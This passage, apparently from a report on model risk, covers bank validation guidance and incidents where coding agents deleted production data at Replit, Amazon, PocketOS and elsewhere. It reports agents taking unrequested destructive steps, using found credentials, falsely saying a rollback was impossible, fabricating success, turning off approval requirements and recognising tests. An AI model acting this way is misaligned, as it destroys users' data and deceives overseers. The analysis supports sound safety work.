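The researchers then trained models on each kind of label. Models that learned from the descriptions were more likely to report a violation where people applying the rule saw none. They were least accurate on cases that people disagreed about. The study did not establish why people were more lenient when applying a rule. One plausible reason is that a verdict has consequences for somebody, so people give the benefit of the doubt.

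If people describe 40 of 100 dogs as aggressive but would ban only 25, a model that learned the descriptions perfectly would ban all 40, including 15 that people would have allowed to stay. The people who described those 15 dogs were right about how they looked, and the landlord who wrote the rule had no view on these particular dogs. The developer misunderstood the labels and chose to treat descriptions as decisions about whether a dog broke the rule. The developer would probably let one of the 15 dogs stay too after seeing it and reading the rule.

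The model would have banned the 15 dogs even though every description was correct and a caretaker applying the rule in person would have let them stay, so this is a case of origination. It is also a case of a sound model used wrongly, because the model predicts very well how people would describe a dog.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the error. Developers usually hold back part of the labelled data and check the model's answers against it. In this example the model would score 100% on the descriptions they held back, but only 85% against people's verdicts. Under SR 11-7, banks should identify and justify any data that stands in for what they want to measure. A reviewer who followed that advice would ask what question the people who supplied the labels had answered.

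### How banks check their models

Under SR 11-7, a bank keeps an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it has recently retired. Each entry describes what the model is for, where its inputs come from, any limits on its use, who is responsible for it and when the bank will next check it. The inventory also shows which models use the outputs of others. If one model estimates house prices and another uses those estimates to set interest rates, an error in the estimates will affect the rates.

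Before a bank uses a model, reviewers examine its design, including the theory, data and main assumptions, and compare these with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and try extreme values to find where the model stops working. A tester who entered an income of 3.4 into the invented lender's program might have asked how such a figure could arise, and so found the program's fault with decimal points. If the review finds serious problems, the bank should tightly restrict the model's use, or not use it at all, until it has solved them.

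Once outcomes are available, the bank compares them with the model's predictions. For VaR this means counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, a form of back-testing. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on 5% of days. If daily profits and losses are normally distributed, a VaR that is half what it should be is only 0.82 standard deviations from the average, and losses exceed it on about 20.5% of days. If the VaR is 10% too low, they exceed it on about 6.9% of days.

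| Trading days | Expected days beyond a correct VaR | Beyond a VaR 10% too low | Beyond a VaR 50% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 60 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 250 | 12.5 | 17 | 51 |

An error that halved the VaR would be hard to mistake for bad luck after three months. The smaller error might go unnoticed for much longer, because even a correct model would produce 17 or more days with losses above the VaR in about one year out of eight. These figures assume that the desk's risk stays the same and that one day's losses do not affect the next day's, which is seldom true in a crisis.

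Adding a safety margin is not a reliable substitute for finding the error. Suppose the bank with the faulty spreadsheet used the more cautious 99% level, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.326. The desk's VaR would rise from $49 million to about $70 million, still well below the correct figure at the 95% level. The Federal Reserve and OCC similarly warned that an extreme point on a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative.

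Back-testing works best when outcomes arrive quickly and the bank can see all of them. A trading desk knows its profit or loss every day, but a mortgage borrower may take years to default. For models with slow outcomes, SR 11-7 recommends early-warning measures, such as the number of borrowers who miss their first payments. Wrongful refusals are even harder to detect, because the lender never learns that the applicants would have repaid. If a model wrongly refuses 2,000 good applicants a day, the lender's records of approved loans could still look excellent.

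The bank can also run a second model on the same cases and investigate where the two disagree, though agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both were trained on the same data. It can study overrides, the cases in which staff reject a model's output. If staff often override a model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs repair. Because customers, markets and sources of data change, SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year.

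All these checks depend on someone who is willing and able to object. Regulators call this "effective challenge", which requires incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should not gain from a model's approval, they need to understand both the mathematics and the business, and they need enough authority to make the bank change or withdraw a model. JPMorgan's reviewers appear to have been competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were prone to error, but they did not make the bank fix the spreadsheets before using the model.

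Banks also have to consider model risk in aggregate. Several models may depend on the same assumption about interest rates or on the same supplier's data, so one error can affect them all. According to the SEC, one employee at Two Sigma deliberately hid a dependence of this kind among the firm's models. A bank can usually examine only its own models, so it can't tell whether other lenders' models share their errors.

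It is hard to judge how well validation works because banks seldom publish the errors their reviewers find. The public mostly learns about flawed models that passed review. JPMorgan's case shows that a bank can go through the steps of validation and still miss a basic arithmetic error, but it doesn't show how often that happens. A fairer test would be to plant known errors in a sample of models and count how many the reviewers find. SR 11-7 suggests the weaker measure of whether validation has led the bank to change its models. The regulators accepted that good modelling and thorough validation could not eliminate model risk, and advised banks to limit how far they rely on any model.

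### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, aggregate risk and the comparison of predictions with outcomes, but it covers fewer systems and gives banks more freedom.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
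|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet is not a model |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
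| Reviewers | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Experts with enough independence to be objective |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

The older guidance applied to all banks that the Federal Reserve supervised, according to the cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2011). The new guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business.

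SR 26-2 is not enforceable, so a bank can skip the checks it recommends without breaching anything. It states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A similar model can carry very different risks at two banks, and an annual review of a harmless model takes expert time that a dangerous one may need. SR 26-2 asks banks to concentrate on models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. But the bank judges which models are important, and a faulty model can make the portfolio it measures look safe. JPMorgan's new method, for example, gave its office a VaR of $67 million, about half the figure from the old method.

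The narrower definition matters for failures in ordinary software. SR 26-2 excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" that do not rest on statistical, economic or financial theories. A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. A router like Knight's, which sends out orders until it has filled the customer's order, would apparently fall outside the definition. It might have fallen outside the older one too, since it produces orders rather than estimates. Knight was a broker, not a bank, so the market access rule was more relevant.

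Robodebt's averaging illustrates the change. It used an assumption about people's incomes to produce an estimate, so a bank using such a method could reasonably have treated it as a model under the 2011 definition. Under the 2026 definition it looks more like simple arithmetic, even though the assumption made the results wrong. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would almost certainly still count as a model because it applied statistical theory, even though the bank ran it in spreadsheets.

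The guidance excludes generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI (which includes language-model agents) because, the regulators said, both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI, such as conventional machine-learning models that predict defaults. Banks still have to decide what controls are appropriate for the excluded systems, guided by their general risk management.

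Many pipelines will combine both kinds of system. At the invented lender, for example, the language model made up an income for the blurred pay slip, and a statistical model might use that income to predict whether the applicant will repay. SR 26-2 covers the statistical model but not the language model, and the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk. A careful reviewer would therefore ask where the incomes came from, because checking only the statistical model's formula would not reveal the error.

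In April 2026 the regulators planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

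## What went wrong when companies let language-model agents act

American bank regulators left agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance, but software companies were already letting language-model agents change live systems. In several cases since July 2025, a company has lost data or a service after an agent reportedly took a destructive step nobody had requested. The people involved mostly agree on what was lost, but disagree on whether to blame the agent's choice or the access someone had given it.

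### How an agent gets its task, tools and credentials

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software called a harness, which sends the model the user's task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. When the model's output is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, the harness carries out the request and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness ends the run.

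Outside services, such as database hosts, require a credential, often a token, which is a long string of characters that works like a key. A user may give the agent a token, the harness may use the user's own login, or the agent may find a token in a file. The service checks whether the token allows an action, but it can't check whether anyone requested that action.

A company can limit an agent through written instructions, the harness or the service. An instruction such as "don't change the live database" is only more text for the model, which may not follow it. Even when the model disregards its instructions, the harness can wait for a person's approval before running a command, and the service can refuse any request beyond the token's scope.

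Software companies usually separate the production system, which customers use, from a development or staging copy where staff test changes. At Replit and PocketOS, agents doing development work destroyed production data.

### Replit's deletion of a customer's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a production database after nine days of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

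Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing on Replit's platform could enforce the freeze. The platform also used one database for both development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent could therefore alter live records while working on the test version.

The agent made some database queries that came back empty. It then ran "db:push" without permission, according to its own explanation, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code and can erase data in the process. At first the agent reported only that the database "appears empty" and that something had apparently cleared it since Lemkin last logged in.

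The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, described rollbacks as covering database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data.

The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which many news stories repeated, is weak evidence of what happened. The agent generated it when Lemkin asked for an explanation, and also gave him false information about rollbacks. Investigators can use a log to confirm which command ran, but a model's later account of its reasons is much harder to check.

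The deletion and the false report are separate errors. Lemkin's instruction was right, but the agent ran the deletion anyway. A human developer told eleven times to leave the system alone would probably not have run the command. The deletion originated in the software when judged against the instruction. But the same command would have damaged only test data if Replit had kept separate test and production databases, so it was a joint failure when Replit's design is also considered.

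Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit began to separate the two kinds of database automatically and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Lemkin might also have acted sooner. Some of the eleven warnings probably followed earlier breaches of the freeze, which would have given him reason to expect another.

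Tighter permissions would not have prevented the agent's false report that a rollback was impossible. SaaStr attributes the report partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation, but a support worker without the manual could have admitted not knowing. Nobody had told the agent that a rollback was impossible, so this error originated in the software too. It could have done more lasting harm than the deletion by stopping people from trying to restore recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the report.

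### Kiro and the outage that Amazon called user error

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, in one region of mainland China. The outage reportedly lasted about 13 hours (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442*). The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Its unnamed sources said Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on (CRN, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). They also said that AI tools had the same permissions as human workers and that the tools' output did not need the usual approval (TechRadar, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*).

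Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and Amazon argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had inquired about it, and that a second incident in the newspaper's report had never affected AWS. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an Amazon spokesperson's statement that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before acting.

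Amazon did not say what Kiro had done. Its statement is compatible with the Financial Times's central claim, because an engineer could have misconfigured the role and Kiro could then have used it to delete the environment. In that case, both the misconfiguration and the deletion would be causes under the "but for" test, and "user error, not AI" would describe only one of them.

The classification depends on what the engineer asked for, which neither side has made public. If the engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment, the agent carried out a human misjudgment. An engineer doing the same by hand could have caused much the same outage, so the gain would be about 1 and the automation would not have amplified the error. If the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro rebuilt the environment instead, no person decided to rebuild. In that case, if an engineer would not have chosen to rebuild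 either, the outage was a joint failure, because a correctly configured role would still have prevented it.

Amazon's comparison with manual work shows only that a person could have caused the outage, while the process question is whether a person would have. This is unclear, since engineers do sometimes delete and rebuild an environment they believe is disposable. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, but a reviewer might catch either kind of mistake, so the new rule doesn't show which one happened.

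### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which blames both Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

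The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without asking, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single deletion request through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the service commands. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

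No one had asked the agent to delete the volume. Crane's project rules told it not to guess, and the agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requested them. The second rule did not mention storage volumes, but any developer would have understood its purpose. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, it meant to destroy test data and was wrong about what the volume contained. But the agent gave this explanation after the event, as Replit's agent did, so it may not be accurate.

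The accounts differ on the token and the backups.

| Question | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What was the token? | One created to manage web domains, with no warning that it could delete data | An account-wide token, the broadest kind Railway offers |
| Could PocketOS have used a narrower one? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, but Railway's process did not make the choice obvious |
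| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, but the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable |
| Was the data recoverable? | Still unknown after more than 30 hours | Yes, Railway recovered it |

The descriptions of the token are compatible, since someone could create an account-wide token for a narrow purpose. Crane and Abdelwahab contradict each other on whether narrower tokens existed, though Crane was writing about tokens for Railway's command-line tool and Abdelwahab about Railway's tokens in general. They differ over recovery mostly because Crane wrote before Railway had restored the data. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and a customer who read this had little reason to expect another copy.

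Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. PocketOS had its data back two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The off-site copies prevented permanent loss, but the delay in confirming they were usable made the weekend much worse.

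The staging task was a reasonable request, and a developer with a mismatched credential would normally correct it or ask a colleague. The deletion therefore originated in the software if only the task is considered. It was a joint failure if the token is also considered, because a token that worked only for domains would have prevented it.

A developer might also have mistaken the volume for a staging one. But people usually delete volumes through Railway's website, which already waited 48 hours before erasing anything and let the customer cancel. The agent used Railway's API, which had no such delay, so it bypassed a protection that a person would probably have had. The same mistake made through the website might have done almost no harm. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API.

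### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covers both this report and the broadcaster's reply.

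The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited season was lost, that Mastiff's backup had not worked and that the premiere would move to the following year. The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the programmes again. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, attributed the loss to the "human factor" and said that an AI agent acting independently did not cause it. Her account does not rule out that a person gave an AI tool a mistaken instruction.

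The available facts are not enough to classify the incident. If an agent deleted the files without being asked, the error originated in the software or was a joint failure. If a person chose the wrong files and a tool deleted them, the error was human. The tool may then have added nothing to the harm, since a person can delete a folder in seconds. In either case, the files would not have been lost if the backup had worked.

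### Why "the agent was given access" does not settle the matter

The case for blaming the agents' access is strong. Separate databases at Replit or a token with narrower permissions at PocketOS would have protected the live data whatever the agent requested. Crane, who blames the agent's maker as well as the host, argues that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the services it uses must set the limits. A company takes a large risk if it relies on a written rule to protect its only copy of something.

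But the agent's request was also a necessary cause. The PocketOS token was a latent fault that did no harm until the agent used it, just as Knight Capital's old trading code stayed inactive until new orders carried its flag. Investigating only why the token was so powerful would not explain why a credential problem led to a deletion.

An agent's access may also let it do things that its user has not authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of a new family of models, describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that was authorised to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The agent could not find machines with the names the user had given where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that some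 unsaved work might have been lost.

That user had given the agent access and asked it to delete machines, but not the ones it deleted. A token restricted to the three named machines would have prevented the mistake. But few people would create a new token for every request, and an agent that regularly deletes old machines needs permission to delete machines, so its choice of machine matters more than its access.

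Sometimes an agent acquires access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI describes another case in which Sol searched for stored credentials and copied them to a different computer to restart a job. In one simulation, Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in another simulation, the model set up an automatic helper with every available permission and turned off the approval requirement.

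Clearer instructions help, but confusion may not explain all of these actions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them.

Users can also accept risks knowingly. In July 2026 a user complained that Sol had deleted files, then acknowledged having turned on a mode that gave it full access to the computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI had recommended supervising the model during long coding jobs. The user's choice to let the agent work without interruption made the deletion possible, but it was not a request to delete the files.

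The chance of a lasting loss on any one run can be written as

chance of loss = chance of a harmful request × chance that access allows it × chance that nobody can undo it,

where the second and third chances apply to harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes such a request once in 10,000 runs, the service allows half of these requests, and the company cannot undo one in five of those it allows. The result is one lasting loss in 100,000 runs. Halving any of the three chances halves the losses. Working backups can therefore prevent most of the harm from an error that originated in the agent, but the fact that they would have helped doesn't mean that the missing backup made the decision.

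### How often agents take destructive actions

AI companies have begun to publish measurements that address this question, which cannot be answered from public incidents. The table combines figures from two sources. One is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which also gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other is *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

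| Measurement | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of destructive actions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% of tests |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's workplace tests: destructive actions, without a confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% of tests |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's simulated internal coding tasks: serious misbehaviour of any kind | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% of tasks |
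| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% |

Each company's newer models did better than its older ones on the same test, which is good evidence of improvement in the situations tested. The two companies' rates are not comparable because their tests differ. The rates also do not measure how often agents destroy data at work. OpenAI deliberately made its workplace tests difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, though every task had a safe solution. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, failed 8.2% of Anthropic's tests, but this does not mean that it deletes something in one of every twelve ordinary tasks.

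OpenAI also repeated its workplace tests with a confirmation policy, a written instruction telling the model when to stop and ask the user. With the policy in place, none of the four models tested took a destructive action, and Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Written instructions therefore help substantially, even though the model can disregard them.

Seeing no failures in testing does not prove that the true failure rate is zero. If the true chance of a failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 tests with no failures, a true rate as high as 1% remains plausible. This limit applies only to situations like those in the tests.

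The simulated coding tasks are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took records of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model continue from there with simulated tools. An automatic monitor graded the result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

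Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one in 740. Neither received a grade 4 flag. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, but the total does not show how many of them would involve deleted data. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the step that preceded the deletion at PocketOS.

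These numbers have several weaknesses. The monitor can miss misbehaviour or flag harmless actions, and the simulation covered only the last turn of each task. OpenAI's staff may also give agents different work than other users do. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, and a model may behave better when it recognises one. OpenAI recommends treating the results more as a signal of risk inside the company than as a measure of safety elsewhere.

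The rate of unwanted actions can be much lower per completion than per agent run. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single output from the model, and one agent run can contain many. If each run had 100 completions, a rate just under 0.01% could mean a problem in nearly 1% of runs.

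Collections of real incidents are even harder to turn into a rate. The AI Incident Database lists both the Replit deletion and the Kiro outage, but it only covers incidents that someone has made public. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for securing AI agents, so it has an interest in a high number, and the count remains a vendor's claim until someone traces each case to a first-hand account. A careful count would also need a rule for disputed cases such as Kiro.

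The best-known incidents are not representative. Lemkin and Crane described their losses on social media, and chief executives replied. A Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, posted *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* on the company's support forum, reporting that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. The post received no public replies. Companies may prefer to keep such losses private, and a deletion that someone reverses within minutes rarely becomes news. Reporting can also exaggerate the problem, because an agent is easy to blame for a person's mistake.

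There is also no public count of agent runs that end without trouble. According to TechRadar, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week. A company with 10,000 developers who each started ten agent runs a week would have 5.2 million runs a year. One serious loss among those runs would be a rate of one in 5.2 million, but if the company had kept another 51 losses private, the true rate would be one in 100,000.

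Engineers delete production databases by mistake too, and the laboratories' tests do not include a human comparison group. To find out whether agents make such losses more common, researchers would also need to know how often engineers destroy data doing the same work with the same access.

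## Where errors enter language-model pipelines and how they spread

Public accounts of the incidents at Replit and PocketOS focus on the command that deleted the data. But the error behind such a command can enter a run much earlier, for example when an agent misreads a result or guesses at a fact. Researchers look for that point by reading every message, tool request and result in the run's record. They have also planted errors in working systems and measured how far those errors spread.

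### The origins of 95 failures

Wang and colleagues applied their classification of faults to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, whose agents share a task by sending one another messages. The runs came from two public collections of question-answering and programming tasks. For each run, a separate instance of the language model Claude read the whole record, looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and identified the step where it occurred.

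| How the error began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision, although the information was adequate | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or the connection to it | 7 | 7% |
| Defective brief | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

In some of the fabrications, an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real password or file name, and the tool reported success. Fabrication is the clearest form of origination in these runs because nobody believed the invented fact beforehand. In ten runs, the error began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different question instead of the real one.

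In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through the run. It typically took another two-thirds of the run to show up in the final output. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

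An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that still relied on the mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another collection, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

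### A harness fault blamed on agents

The larger collection includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator, which plans and assigns the work. In 26 of these runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

People had already labelled every run in the collection with the agent they held responsible for the failure. In these 25 runs, they blamed the orchestrator in four and another agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in 21. They could not blame the harness because the labelling scheme only allowed for agents. Wang and colleagues found the fault with a simple text search, so this result does not depend on a language model's judgment.

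The labels may still be partly right. An agent could have made a mistake that would have ruined the answer even without the filter, and in eight of the annotated runs the harness fault was a second, independent cause. But the printed answer originated in ordinary software, like Citigroup's default price of minus one.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each failed run, the annotating model also judged which controls could have observed the error and acted on it, and which one would have done so most directly.

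| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence agents ignored | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
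| Tests of the output | 21% | 8 |

Recording sources was most often the direct remedy because it would have exposed fabrications. Resetting the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agents would have repeated the error after a reset because the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule.

These figures are judgments about what might have helped. Nobody re-ran the tasks with the controls in place, and a judge with access to the evidence might still have ignored it, as the agents did.

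### Why 4% is not the human share

The study's tasks gave people little opportunity to make mistakes, which is the main reason its table of origins can't be used as evidence that people cause only 4% of failures and software originates the rest. Researchers wrote the questions and settled the right answers in advance. No manager misread a policy, and no engineer gave an agent too much access. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents did not change any shared or outside system.

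Such a study would miss nearly all amplified errors. If a lender misreads a rule and an agent applies that reading perfectly, as instructed, a benchmark built on the same reading counts the result as a success. The category of defective briefs is also narrow, because when an agent should have noticed that its brief was wrong, the error is counted as the agent's.

The systems are also fairly old. Both collections appeared in 2025, and newer models may fail in different ways. Within the study, the mix of initial errors depended heavily on the system. Fabrication started 39% of the failures of CaptainAgent, which assembles teams of role-playing experts, but only 7% of Magentic-One's. The sample had 59 CaptainAgent runs and 29 Magentic-One runs. If those numbers were reversed, fabrication's share of the 88 runs would fall from 28% to about 18%.

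The annotation adds more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues did not have people check the categories, and they expect that a human check would change some of them. They did compare the timing with human labels, and in 59% of the 88 runs the model placed the error within one step of the point people had called decisive. There were also only four defective briefs, so even if the runs were a random sample of similar tasks, the true share of such briefs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

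### A larger study of coding agents

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. They combined seven models with three harnesses and gave every combination the same 89 tasks. In each failed run, they looked for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure. A language model drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and decided the final labels.

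| | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 95 failed | 1,184 failed, 610 successful |
| Final labels | Language model | People |
| Typical point of entry | 18% of the way through | Step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| Most common origin | Wrong decision, 42% | False premise, 30.7% |
| Fabrication | Began 26% of failures | Occurred in 26% of failures, usually after the decisive error |

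A false premise is an assumption about the task or the computer that the agent did not check. The PocketOS agent later described guessing that its deletion would affect only staging, which would be a false premise. Gaps in the agent's knowledge caused another 24% of the failures, and neglect of a stated requirement caused 15%. The study had no category for mistaken instructions, so it cannot show what share of failures people caused either.

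In one run, the agent tried to move into the folder that held a project's code. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake first became visible 21 steps later, at step 23, when a command reported that the folder was not a code repository.

The two 26% figures for fabrication measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted invented facts that started a failure. Zhao and colleagues counted runs in which the agent claimed success based on invented evidence. Of this fabrication, 84% began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered. An agent that has already failed can therefore add a second error by hiding the first, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly reported that a rollback would not work.

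The median gap between the decisive error and the point where the run could no longer recover was one step, which left little time to intervene. When a separate model read the runs from the beginning, it flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before that point. It detected more when it had the task's requirements, because many actions look sensible to an observer who does not know what the user asked for.

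### Errors over many steps

Long runs give errors more chances to enter. Suppose every step has the same chance *p* of being right, and the result of one step does not affect another. The chance that a run of *t* steps contains no error is then

chance of an error-free run = *p*ᵗ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of runs are error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
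| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 693 |

The last column is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy can matter greatly. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a single-step test, but it makes it feasible to complete a task ten times as long.

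The formula is only a rough guide, partly because a run can contain an error and still succeed. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs four out of five of those errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance that a 100-step run has no lasting errors is then 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, compared with 37% if the agent repairs nothing.

Errors are also not independent, because an early error can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first step right. But even the best model in the first test, answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

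Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carried-over mistakes alone don't explain the decline. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. One possible reason is that a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

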